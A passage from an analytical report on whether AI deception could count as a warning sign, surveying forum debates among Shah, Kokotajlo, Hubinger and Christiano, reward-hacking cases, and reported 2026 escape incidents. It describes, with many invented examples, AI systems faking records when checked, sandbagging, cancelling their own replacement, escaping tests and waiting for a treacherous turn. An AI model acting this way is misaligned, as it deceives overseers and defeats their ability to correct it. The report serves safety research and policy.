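Deception would have a better chance of qualifying as a canary if the experts started from a different event, such as an AI system escaping human control. To escape, a system might need to pass safety tests that it ought to fail, obtain money or computers, and hide copies of itself. Deceiving people would help with all of these, so deception would have at least three outgoing arrows. It would also be a bottleneck if escape were impossible without it, but that is doubtful, because a system might break through computer security without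 misleading anyone, or people might hand over control.

The experts would also have to agree that AI systems could not already deceive people in the relevant sense, since a milestone already passed gives no warning. And they would need to be able to recognize when systems gained that ability. A successful deception is hidden from the people who most need to know about it, whereas a company whose AI proves a theorem will usually announce it.

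A more natural use of the method would be to make deception the event and look for its canaries. One might be the ability to track what a particular person knows. Cremer and Whittlestone treat voter manipulation similarly, as the harm to be foreseen rather than a warning sign.

Counting only outgoing arrows also ignores a reason why deception could be informative. If deception requires every ability that leads to it, a single confirmed case would prove that a system already had all of them. That would be useful evidence of how capable the system is, even if deception makes nothing else possible. But the case would be hard to confirm, as with the dog that whines at the door.

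### Limits and later work

Cremer and Whittlestone call their graph "far from definitive" because they drew it alone. They acknowledge that the method assumes some delay between a canary and whatever follows it, and that this delay might sometimes be very short, so they suggest that future graphs include time estimates. Their graph neither supports nor refutes Etzioni's claim of ample time, because its arrows show what depends on what, not how long the next step takes.

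Cremer and Whittlestone also worried that the method could speed up AI development. A map showing which obstacles hold back the most other abilities would help regulators, but it would help a company deciding what to work on next at least as much. They thought the benefits of public debate would probably outweigh this risk. That may be true if the debate happens in time, but a company can act on a map much faster than a citizens' jury can.

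They also prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary. They argue that it is better to spend slightly too much on monitoring than to miss something important. This is reasonable if watching each canary takes little effort. But a lower threshold makes the list longer, and they drew the arrows to avoid having to watch everything.

Cremer and Whittlestone defend the approach by arguing that an imperfect map is better than none, because officials would otherwise rely on the guesses of individual scholars. They accepted that the only way to find out how accurate the method is would be to try it and track its predictions. In 2020 they presented the trial as the basis for a full study with a broader range of experts. A book reprinted the 2021 paper in 2024, but they did not add a new trial.

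Heitmann and colleagues used a similar design, which they may have arrived at independently. Through expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop, they identified eight indicators of progress on the limits of current AI. For each indicator, they assessed the evidence so far and suggested what further evidence would be relevant. This guidance makes the indicators easier to apply than the canaries of 2021, which came without it.

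Heitmann and colleagues describe limits including poor performance on certain kinds of task, unreliability, difficulty adapting and a low capacity for original insight. Deception is not among them. The point about original insight quickly became outdated, since AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, an interview summary from October 2025, mentions experts' warnings that highly capable systems could threaten national security if they are not reliably aligned with human intentions. But a system could overcome every limit that Heitmann and colleagues describe and be either honest or deceptive.

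## Warning-shot lists of 2020 and 2021 that name deception

Etzioni's canaries were all abilities that most people would have welcomed. In March 2020, a month after his article appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo instead asked users of an online forum about failures, and wanted plausible examples of warning shots. Some who answered him, or argued with him over the following year, described AI systems that lie, steal and hide what they have done.

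### Employees that embezzle

Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the officials, AI researchers and other relevant people who had dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea.

He doubted that anything like this would happen. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to frighten anyone and one too clever to fail, and that a system within that range would probably realise it could fail and wait. The likeliest exception he could think of was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1 per cent chance of success. He gave something like this about a 5 per cent chance.

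Paul Christiano gave the answer most relevant to deception, which Peter McCluskey quotes in *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021). Christiano expected plenty of AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice, "and then to cover up the fact that they've failed". He predicted that AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. He expected such events to be rare but occasionally make headlines.

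Not all of these require deception. A threat works only if the victim hears it, and a soldier can desert by walking away, but embezzlement usually depends on false accounts. The cover-up is the clearest sign of strategic deception in the answer, since a system that hides a failure is acting on what people might find out. Christiano was more careful about motive, and wrote only that the failures would "seem like" malice.

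He also thought Kokotajlo's bar was too high. By that standard, he wrote, COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for a pandemic that ends civilisation, and there might never be another warning shot for any risk of that size. Kokotajlo agreed to consider events that would persuade 10 per cent of sceptics. He still thought that a single embezzling AI would not persuade half of them, because the rest could call it an isolated case and say that stealing money is a long way from taking over the world. But he conceded that his definition had unfairly covered only single events, since a series of smaller ones could persuade just as many people. A series is harder to use as an alarm, though, because nobody can say which incident should set it off.

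Christiano thought engineers would probably eliminate failures one by one, until the only ones left came from systems patient enough to wait for a good opportunity. Whether the earlier incidents had served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them. A fall in the number of embezzling AIs, or in any other sign on such a list, could therefore mean either that engineers had solved the problem or that they had removed only the systems that acted too early.

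The other replies had little to do with deception. One person imagined an AI that doesn't understand that it runs on a particular computer, and so cripples itself by destroying the wrong data centre. Another described an AI that is designed to damage its own case within the hour and might hack a nuclear missile and aim it at itself.

### Five ways to notice a deceptive system

A second discussion began in December 2020, when Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AI systems would probably be so alike that deceptive ones could wait and act together, leaving people without a warning. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments and listed five ways people might get a warning shot for deception. The examples below are invented.

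- A system too crude to have real aims does something bad, and it becomes clear that a more capable system built the same way would deceive people. For example, a homework helper trained on pupils' ratings tells every pupil that their essay is excellent.
- A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, tries to deceive people and bungles it. A stock-keeping program might order computers for its own use and record them as printer paper, but forget about the delivery note.
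- A capable misaligned system is about to be replaced, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail. The night before an upgrade, a scheduling assistant might write to the engineers in their manager's name to cancel it.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned. A researcher could tell it that nobody will be monitoring it over the weekend, and record what it does.
- Another AI demonstrates it. An auditing program might compare a trading system's reports with the bank's records and find that they disagree.

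Shah thought that similarity between AI systems would make only the last of these less likely. Much of his confidence rested on crude systems, bungled plans and human demonstrations. He also saw no reason to assume that a system able to deceive people would be able to hide that it was doing so.

These routes would provide different kinds of evidence. The stock-keeping program and the scheduling assistant are caught deceiving people. The homework helper gives a false impression, but there is no sign that it models what pupils believe. Its case is therefore only one of misleading appearance, though it is also a warning about later systems. Someone could also show that a system has the wrong aims without showing that it has ever misled anyone.

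Kokotajlo thought a deceptive system might well keep quiet, like sailors planning a mutiny. They say nothing until enough of them are ready, so the captain may get no warning even though their skill and discontent have grown gradually. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but did not think it mattered much. He was thinking of systems that successfully deceive people about smaller things, such as one that persuades a chief executive to hand over all the company's money and then spends it on something else. He said people constantly deceive each other in such ways without waiting until they can rule the world, and asked why AI systems would be different.

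Kokotajlo replied that the chief executive would try to recover the money, or at least shut the system down. An AI with long-term plans would therefore have a reason to hold back, but the consequences might not deter one that could reach its goal in an afternoon. They could both be right about different systems. If so, the first AI systems caught would tend to have modest or short-term goals, and sceptics could fairly say that these were not the systems people had worried about most.

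### A list with probabilities

Kokotajlo eventually suggested that he and Shah stop arguing about words and use numbers. He asked for a scale of warning shots from very minor to very major, with examples and a probability for each level. Shah's reply, which came after a break in the conversation and probably dates from early 2021, is much more explicit about deception than the survey milestones or the canaries.

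Shah's lowest level was for events that people shrug off. The next three were minor incidents that do some damage, mostly to reputation and trust, moderate ones comparable to crimes, and major ones that cause great damage and would be huge news. The highest level was a failed attempt to take over the world. The last column of the table uses the senses of deception set out at the start of this report.

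| Level and probability | Shah's example | Sense of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Already happened | A boat in a racing game circles to collect bonuses and never finishes the race | None |
| Already happened | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it seems to be grasping it | Misleading appearance |
| Already happened | GPT-3 answers nonsense questions with "a straight face", though a better prompt shows it can recognise them | Misleading appearance at most |
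| Minor, 95 per cent | An assistant insists on arranging a meeting by email, and says it doesn't know how to use a scheduling website that it could use | Strategic deception about its abilities |
| Minor, 95 per cent | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that the user would disapprove | Strategic deception, if it does this to hide the dust |
| Moderate, 90 per cent | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | Strategic deception |
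| Moderate, 90 per cent | An AI knowingly runs a Ponzi scheme that its designers would not endorse | Strategic deception, mainly of investors |
| Moderate, 90 per cent | An AI helps minors find online shops that sell drugs and alcohol | None |
| Major, 60 per cent | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone, including its designers, because they would try to stop it | Strategic deception |
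| Major, 60 per cent | An AI captures a rival company's employees and tortures them for its secrets | None stated |
| Failed takeover, 20 per cent | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | None stated, though the plan might need it |

Five of the eleven examples fit strategic deception, ranging from a small lie about a website to a bombing. The cleaning robot resembles the one in Alex Kozak's comment to the White House, but Shah added that the robot knows the user would disapprove. This makes the example more serious, because a robot that had only learned that a clear floor earns praise might do the same thing without knowing it was hiding anything.

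Shah admitted that his examples of major incidents felt somewhat implausible. He thought this was mostly because he didn't know how someone without scruples would best pursue a goal. He chose 20 per cent for a failed takeover largely because he considered it unlikely but could not rule it out. He left out cases in which one AI stops another, because people would already have lost control by then and the warning would not help them.

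### What the percentages mean

Shah's figures are conditional, in a way that he called weird, so the 90 per cent for something like embezzlement is not the overall chance that an AI will commit it. For each level, he assumed that AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage were already doing a significant amount of the world's work, and that nobody had yet solved the problem in practice. He also assumed that AI would improve without a sudden jump, since that was the case he and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

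He added the main condition because people might solve the problem before any warning shot occurred, or there might be no problem to solve. Either would lower the chance of a warning shot without supporting Kokotajlo's view that deceptive systems would lie low. Shah considered looking only at futures that end in catastrophe, but that would also have biased the figures downward, because catastrophe is more likely when nobody gets a warning.

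To turn one of his figures into an ordinary forecast, a reader has to add two more estimates. Let W be a warning shot of a given level, and U the situation in which the problem is still unsolved when sufficiently capable systems are at work. Then

P(W) = P(W | U) × P(U) + P(W | not U) × P(not U)

Suppose a reader accepts Shah's 90 per cent for moderate incidents, thinks U is as likely as not, and gives such an incident a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The forecast is then

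0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Shah's estimates are conditional, so a reader can accept them and still expect a moderate incident only half the time. The condition also differs between levels, because an AI able to embezzle money may arrive long before one able to bomb a building. The figures of 90 and 60 per cent therefore cannot be divided to give the chance that a moderate incident leads to a major one.

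Each percentage is a probability for a level of harm, not for deception, and the examples only illustrate that level. An AI that directed teenagers to a shop selling vodka could fulfil the 90 per cent prediction without misleading anyone. Shah evidently expected deception to be common among these incidents, since he used it as an example so often, but he never estimated how common.

### The robot hand

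The simulated hand came from research that Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody could write down a formula for success, so they had a person watch two clips of the system's behaviour at a time, each a second or two long, and choose the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to give scores that fitted these choices. The system then practised to raise its score, and the person judged new clips of the result.

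If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the predictor gives to the two clips, the method treats the chance that the person prefers the first as

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either one. If the first clip leads by 2 points, the chance that the person chooses it is about 88 per cent. The researchers adjusted the predictor until these probabilities matched the person's choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't refer to the ball, so the predictor learns what looks good to the person watching, which matches a successful grasp only if the person can see properly.

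In this case the person could not, because depth was hard to judge on a flat video and a hand between the camera and the ball looked as if it was holding the ball. The person picked clips like that in comparisons, the predictor scored them highly, and the system learned to put its hand there. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

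Shah labelled this case "deception", and it would probably qualify under the broad definition in the *AI Deception* survey, because the person formed a false belief and the system earned a better score. But the system did not need to represent the person's belief to learn the trick; it only had to repeat whatever had scored well, like the software that wrote "all complaints resolved" every night. The hand would have hovered in the same place for a viewer who already knew about the illusion. After the researchers added the lines, the system changed its behaviour because the scores changed, as in ordinary retraining. The fix therefore doesn't show that the system noticed it was no longer fooling anyone.

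### GPT-3's straight face

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* began with a standard prompt, a list of questions with correct answers, because GPT-3 only continues the text it is given. The list included questions about life expectancy in the United States and the winner of baseball's World Series in 1995. GPT-3 handled many new questions well, but it also treated absurd ones as sensible, answering, for example, that a blade of grass has one eye.

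Other users found that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsense questions if the prompt made clear that some questions might be nonsense and showed how to respond to them. The first prompt had not brought out this ability, so someone might have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Shah therefore filed the case under "hidden capabilities".

This is a weaker case of deception than the robot hand. Every example question in GPT-3's prompt was reasonable and had a confident answer, so another confident answer was a natural continuation, even to a silly question. Users who underestimated GPT-3 had a false belief about its abilities, but there is no evidence that GPT-3 represented that belief or had any goal that the belief served.

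Another episode with GPT-3 in 2020 shows how hard it could be to rule out deception. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, a character failed to tell whether sets of brackets were balanced. Yudkowsky offered $1,000 if OpenAI could say definitively whether GPT-3 had been "deliberately" sandbagging (doing worse than it could), but he expected nobody to claim the money. He was most alarmed that no one knew whether a cleverer process inside GPT-3 had imitated a stupider one.

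The word "deliberately" covers more than one possibility. A model writing a story about someone who is bad at puzzles might work out the right answer and then have the character get it wrong. It would be using its knowledge to produce a mistake, but to make the story believable rather than to deceive the reader. Or GPT-3 may simply have been bad at brackets. A commenter in another of Kokotajlo's exchanges with Shah thought deception was unlikely in this case, and took the case as evidence that people with views like MIRI's suspected deception too readily. One case is weak evidence for that, even if it was a false alarm. Yudkowsky had not claimed that GPT-3 was deceiving anyone, and he was right that its behaviour alone could not settle the question.

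### A cash register that gave away lunch

Shah described one warning shot in far more detail than any item on his graded list. He gave it in an earlier exchange, in which Kokotajlo asked for concrete examples because he kept imagining AI systems that were either clever enough to hide their treachery or too stupid to be treacherous.

In Shah's story, an invented company called Opensoft adapts a large language model to take orders and payment in restaurants. A customer discovers that it gives him a free meal if he says he has just broken up with his partner of ten years. The company expects the system to adapt once people exploit it. Two days later the trick still works, losses have reached millions of dollars, and humans take over the tills.

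After a few months the engineers find the cause. During training the system had almost no control over prices but some control over tips, so it learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. Customers who lied to get a free lunch often felt guilty and left an unusually large tip, and the system had no reason to stop them. Safety researchers at the leading companies then use the case as an example of a capable system that has learned the wrong goal.

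In this story the customers lie, but the AI doesn't mislead anyone. Its owners can see the losses in the accounts straight away, which helps to make the incident a good warning shot, because the harm can be measured in money and the engineers can trace its cause. An AI that took the same amount and falsified the accounts would be a better example of the danger, but people might take much longer to find out.

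In the same exchange, Kokotajlo and Shah discussed what people should conclude if no warning shot had occurred. Kokotajlo imagined that a company, Opensoft, had built a system the size of a human brain, and that MIRI had warned it might already be deceptively aligned. In his scenario, Opensoft replies that AI tends to improve gradually and there have been no warning shots, so any problems will be mild, and it releases the system. Shah thought this scenario quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself. If MIRI claimed that a system had a problem that no earlier system had shown, he would start by assuming MIRI was wrong, though he would also look at its reasons.

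Etzioni had similarly used his living canaries for reassurance. The argument is reasonable for visible faults, such as free lunches, but weaker for deception, because people cannot count deceptions they don't detect. Shah partly recognised this. He said he would use past trends in ability to argue that a system about ten times larger than any before it was extremely unlikely to be able to take over the world, but he did not expect to argue in the same way that it was not deceptive.

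### Two more lists

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, listed developments that might change the world before AGI arrived, from cheap fusion power to a major earthquake in a technology hub. Readers could assign each one a probability and press a button to generate a random future. Kokotajlo had guessed the preset probabilities in a few seconds each, and he warned that it was often unclear what would count as a possibility coming true.

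Two of the entries are warning signs in a general sense. One is an event that gives at least a relevant minority of people compelling evidence that AGI is near, and the other is a convincing real-world example of an AI whose aims have gone wrong. The list does not describe what either might look like, so the second could be a deceptive AI or the cash register.

Deception appears on the list as something people might do with AI. Kokotajlo included much stronger persuasion tools, some of which might talk to their targets directly. He thought governments could use them to control populations, and companies to control employees. He also wrote that propaganda aided by chatbots and deepfakes was one reason societies might become worse at finding out the truth. The list has no entry for an AI that misleads people for its own ends, although he had discussed Christiano's embezzlers three months earlier.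 The omission probably reflects the list's purpose, which was to describe how the world might change, not how an AI might fail.

McCluskey published his list on 23 December 2021. He defined a fire alarm, roughly, as something that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on AI alignment, did at the time. This definition is looser than Yudkowsky's because it requires worry but not common knowledge. McCluskey gave each scenario a probability but said the numbers were off the cuff and he did not intend to defend them. The scenarios could overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

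The scenario closest to deception was "Conspicuously Malicious AI Assistants", under which McCluskey quoted Christiano's prediction. He gave a 30 per cent chance that incidents of this kind would cause a fire alarm, and a further 30 per cent chance that several of them would get a good deal of publicity without causing a clear one. So if such incidents became widely known, he thought researchers were as likely to be alarmed as not. He gave no other scenario more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a valid alarm.

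McCluskey's own examples are much milder than Christiano's. A driverless car takes a longer route to keep its passenger from passing a doughnut shop, or a home assistant orders more junk food than its owner wants. These systems override people's wishes, but they could do so openly. He also thought AI financial assistants might put money into Ponzi schemes, whereas the AI in Shah's example ran one. He doubted that this would cause much alarm because it is hard to tell incompetence from misalignment, and the same difficulty would apply to most of the deceptive acts on Shah's list. He also expected AI employees to cause a few spectacular problems, but too soon before human-level AI to give much warning.

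Strategic deception appears more plainly in one of McCluskey's less likely scenarios, to which he gave a 5 per cent chance. An AI secretly advises a politician, and the first people to express concern about it are dismissed as conspiracy theorists. McCluskey suggested that AI systems might run social media accounts that sound like cranks, so that the public would expect such concerns to be mistaken. He also thought secrecy would keep most people, including most AI experts, from seeing a clear enough pattern for a fire alarm. Such an AI would be about as dangerous as any deceiver on these lists, while being among the least likely to set off an alarm.

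Another scenario, to which he again gave 5 per cent, involves impersonation but leads to false reassurance. A future model called GPT-7 either passes a demanding Turing test or poses as a human and applies for remote jobs at technology companies. It gets hired about as often as people do but rarely lasts more than a few weeks. Some officials and developers conclude that humans have abilities software can't match, and stop worrying.

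### Who would have seen these lists

Etzioni's four canaries appeared in *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine for general readers. Christiano's prediction was a reply to a question on a specialist forum. Shah's percentages were even harder to find, far down a chain of replies among the 46 comments on Hubinger's post. Christiano and Shah must both have had far fewer readers than Etzioni. Christiano's answer reached at least one other list, when McCluskey quoted it 21 months later. But an official or journalist looking for warning signs in 2021 would have been much more likely to read about self-driving cars than about an AI that embezzles money and hides the evidence.

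## Whether a laboratory finding would count as a warning about deception

Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception, while Shah thought several kinds were likely. During the debate, they and Kokotajlo began to suspect that they meant different things by "warning shot". The difference matters most when researchers catch a model deceiving people before anyone outside the laboratory has used the model.

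### Three standards

Hubinger defined a warning shot for a problem as a situation in which "a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm" because of that problem. Under this definition, finding deception while testing a model does not count, but a released model doing harm while trying to avoid detection does, even if the model comes nowhere near taking over the world. Hubinger compared the difference between the two cases to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

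Shah mainly asked whether an event could create consensus among experts. He thought politicians would care about the danger if experts agreed on it and could explain simply what might go wrong. To be convinced, experts would need either compelling evidence or to know that other experts already agreed. Shah accepted that serious harm would be more persuasive but didn't think it was necessary, so a problem that developers caught during training could count.

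Kokotajlo at first thought that an event would count as a warning only if someone died or lost millions of dollars. He was confident that evidence of danger would be plentiful, and wanted an event that would get the attention of people who were ignoring it. Some months earlier, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had instead required a warning shot to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics.

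Hubinger's standard is how much harm an event does, Shah's is how much evidence it provides, and Kokotajlo's 2020 standard is how many people change their minds because of it. Kokotajlo also required deaths or large losses, but only because he expected harm to change minds.

An invented case shows how much these standards differ. A company is testing an AI model that will move customer records into a new database. In one test the transfer fails and 400 records disappear. The model makes up 400 records so that the totals match, and reports success. An engineer notices and repeats the test many times. The model invents records when told that someone will check the totals, and leaves the gap when told that nobody will. The company retrains the model until it stops doing this, then releases it.

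| Standard | Question it answers | Does the database case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Has a deployed model done obvious harm through deception? | No, the company caught it before release |
| Shah | Could this create consensus among experts? | Possibly, if other researchers get the same result |
| Kokotajlo, in the discussion with Shah | Has anyone died or lost millions of dollars? | No |
| Kokotajlo, March 2020 | Have more than half of the sceptics changed their minds? | Almost certainly not |

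A neutral judge could apply Hubinger's standard fairly easily here, because the model was not deployed and harmed nobody. The judge could apply Kokotajlo's 2020 standard only by surveying sceptics before and after the event. Shah's standard requires a prediction about what experts will find convincing, and the retraining makes that prediction harder. Some experts would conclude that ordinary training removes this kind of deception, while others would suspect that the model had learned to hide it better. The engineer could help settle this by testing the retrained model with checks kept hidden from it.

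Later definitions differ in much the same way. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* explains that some people count any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others require a disaster such as mass death. In its example, an AI that tries to break out of its safeguards but is detected before it does any harm counts only in the broad sense. AI Impacts quotes a definition of a warning shot as a global catastrophe, and uses a separate term, "warning sign", for any event that increases concern. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots, a usage under which a laboratory finding can qualify.

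### Harm does not always change minds

Kokotajlo had a plausible reason to require harm, but there is some evidence that even enormous harm would barely change sceptics' minds. The discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* quotes a passage about a study of how far people would revise their estimates of the risk from AI. In that study, if a series of warning shots killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent, which is two and a half times the original figure but still very low. However, people may be poor at predicting how they would react to a disaster.

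Conversely, a harmless result can have a lot of influence. The boat that circled for bonuses instead of finishing its race gave specialists little new evidence, but it was easy to show to other people. Shah considered it a minor warning shot about badly chosen rewards, though he didn't understand why it had impressed so many people. Alex Irpan, who wrote about the limits of training with rewards, was at first annoyed by the attention the boat got, because the point seemed obvious. When he wrote about the problem himself, he found the boat was the most compelling video of it.

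Presentation may also affect which incidents people notice. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes how someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The attack drew little reaction from policymakers. By contrast, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company within two weeks. The article suggests this was partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that the incident mattered. Anthropic had earlier reported that one of its models could escape from a test environment, but the details were deep in a 244-page document.

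Any standard that requires a warning shot to change minds has a problem, because a company that catches its own model deceiving people decides how to announce it and may have good commercial reasons to do so quietly. The database case could then fail to count as a warning shot because of where the company published it.

The Hugging Face incident is also hard to classify under Hubinger's distinction between the laboratory and the world. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), the models escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They attacked a real company, but OpenAI was evaluating them at the time. Anyone applying Hubinger's definition would have to decide whether a model under test counts as deployed once it reaches the internet.

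Klonick (2026) drew a different lesson in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Even people who become more worried may not act differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which coming second is worth almost nothing. In this model, a limited disaster can convince competitors that the danger is greater and still leave them under nearly the same pressure to go first. The disaster makes a real difference only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for harm.

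### Who changed their mind

Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition, and therefore towards expecting more warning shots. He said he was mostly deferring to Shah, who talked to more AI experts and did so more regularly. That was sensible, since they were discussing what would persuade those experts. But neither gave an example of an expert whom a laboratory finding of deception had persuaded.

Hubinger accepted that the similarity of AI systems would not really affect the chance of finding problems in the laboratory, and thought much of the disagreement was about what the term meant. But he and Shah still disagreed about deployed models. Hubinger kept his forecast for them, and when Kokotajlo asked whether it was at least plausible, Shah said no.

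One participant thought "warning shot" suggested actual danger, and proposed calling laboratory findings canaries or wake-up calls instead. Shah agreed this might be better, but wondered about just calling them "evidence". "Canary" would be confusing alongside Cremer and Whittlestone's work, where it means an ability that many other abilities build on. Laboratory findings fit the miners' sense of the word better, since a model that fakes records in a test is already a problem, as bad air in a mine is.

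Kokotajlo later returned to his stricter standard and distinguished strong warning shots, which are failed attempts to take over the world, from weak ones, which are lesser incidents. He expected various weak warning shots but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah thought weak warning shots would make people much more careful, unless they were already being very careful, and that a failed takeover would increase caution even more. The database case would be a very weak warning shot. If Kokotajlo was right, experts might all accept the engineer's finding and still do little about it.

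### Why deceptive systems might wait

Hubinger expected no warning shot by default because he thought advanced AI systems would be very similar. Training the first system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies. Other organisations would mostly license it or imitate its training, since a failed attempt of their own would be expensive. Developers would also use existing systems to help build new ones. If the first system was deceptive and nobody noticed during training, most of the others would probably be deceptive too, with similar goals.

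A deceptive system has less reason to act early if all the systems have the same goals. Otherwise, it might take that risk because its developer is about to replace it with a system that has different goals, or because a rival with different goals might act first.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose a deceptive system has a 5 per cent chance of getting what it wants if it acts today, and a 60 per cent chance if it acts in a year. But there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will still be in use by then. If its replacement would have different goals, the chance of success by waiting is

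0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

If waiting gives the system a lower chance of success than the 5 per cent it has today, it does better by acting now, and will probably fail where people can see it. If its replacement would pursue the same goal, the chance of success by waiting is close to 60 per cent whether or not the system survives. The system then does better by waiting, and people get no warning.

Shah doubted that the systems would be so alike. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but to adapt their systems with different data for different tasks, which could give the systems different aims. He also pointed out that humans are very similar to each other but often fail to cooperate. Hubinger replied that adapting a system to a task would mostly preserve the goals it already had.

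Two other commenters cited historical precedents. One observed that fighter planes of the same period tend to be similar, such as the biplanes of the First World War and the metal monoplanes of the Second. Another replied that the Manhattan Project had developed two atomic bomb designs at once because nobody knew which would work better. A third commenter thought that if companies trained many specialised models by different methods, any one of them might produce a warning, which should make people suspicious of the rest.

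Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to both sides. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three similar incidents, and Meta soon revealed another. Models from different companies had gone wrong in similar ways, as Hubinger might have expected, but they had not waited for a safe moment. Their failure to wait is only weak evidence against his conclusion, because OpenAI's models, at least, were trying to pass a test and may not have had a longer-term goal that gave them a reason to wait.

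Shah's more basic objection was that a deceptive system need not be good at hiding its deception. Hubinger answered that developers would then presumably find out during training and not deploy it. Combined with his definition, this means that very few cases could count as a warning shot, because developers would catch the clumsy systems in the laboratory, where they don't count, and the competent ones would do nothing alarming until it was too late. The main exception would be a system that could pass its tests but was caught afterwards. Hubinger thought this more likely than a failed takeover, though he still didn't expect it.

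Kokotajlo used the comparison with a mutinous crew to argue that a warning might not come even if AI improved gradually. He separated an AI's ability to take over the world from its ability to deceive people and its ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If an AI gets good at deceiving people and judging its chances before it gets good at taking over, its first attempt will probably succeed, because it won't try until it is good at all three.

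The comparison with a crew assumes that nobody reveals the plot. A real captain might hear of it from a loyal sailor, and a mixed collection of AI systems might include one that reported the others. Hubinger's argument about similarity is partly an argument that no system would do so.

Nick Bostrom had described this idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it the "treacherous turn". An AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and turns against them once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom was criticising the natural safety plan of keeping an AI in a confined environment and releasing it only if it behaves well there. A hostile AI that understood the test's purpose would pass it just as a friendly one would. A long record of good behaviour could therefore make people more confident while the danger grew.

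### What this means for a list of signs

Deception would be an unusual item on a list of warning signs, because finding it would tell people much more than not finding it. Suppose an honest system always passes its tests. Let d be the probability, before testing, that a system is deceptive, and let m be the chance that the tests miss a deceptive one. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the system is deceptive becomes

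d × m / (d × m + 1 − d)

Suppose the probability d that a system is deceptive is 20 per cent before testing. If a deceptive system would be clumsy, and tests miss 10 per cent of clumsy deceivers, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If it would be competent, and tests miss 95 per cent of competent deceivers, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 19 per cent. The people most worried about deception are mainly worried about competent deceivers, so a clean result should not reassure them.

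Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a reason to leave deception off a list, because readers might treat a sign that has not appeared as good news, as Etzioni did with his canaries. But a sign can be worth listing even if only its presence is informative. A list could include deception and state that its absence is not evidence of safety.

A list of warning signs that included deception would have to accept laboratory findings. If competent deceivers stay hidden, only clumsy cases can serve as signs, and careful developers will catch many of those before release. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes recent examples. Hubinger's definition would exclude most of the cases that people could see in time.

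Clumsy cases are also easy to dismiss. Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, not a fact they observe. People call an incident a disaster if it did harm, and if it didn't, one person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Gwern expects early attempts at deception to look incompetent and even endearing, like a small child coldly threatening to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow out of it, but they have no such assurance about AI. The database case is easy to dismiss as a minor bug, since the company found the false records, retrained the model and lost nothing.

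Gwern also objects that the usual demand for a warning shot is circular, because it amounts to "I will be convinced by whatever convinces me." This is a fair criticism of Kokotajlo's 2020 standard if people use it to decide when to start worrying. It applies less to Hubinger's standard, since someone can establish that a deployed model did harm without asking whether anyone was convinced.

One way around the problem is to decide in advance which events count, whether or not they alarm anyone. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical industries define incidents by clear criteria and include near misses. American nuclear regulators, for example, count certain events in which a person or a machine activates particular systems. A similar rule for AI could require a company to report any test in which a model gave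 false information about its own work and did so more often when it expected someone to check. The database case would meet that rule as soon as the engineer finished the tests, even if nobody had died, people disagreed about the finding and no one had surveyed the sceptics.

A rule of this kind would settle what to record, but not how worried to be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes further research on which indicators would show that a minor deviation is likely to be a warning of something much worse. It also raises the questions of how far people can extrapolate from such a case and what they should do in response.

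## How precisely the deception signs were defined, tested on later cases

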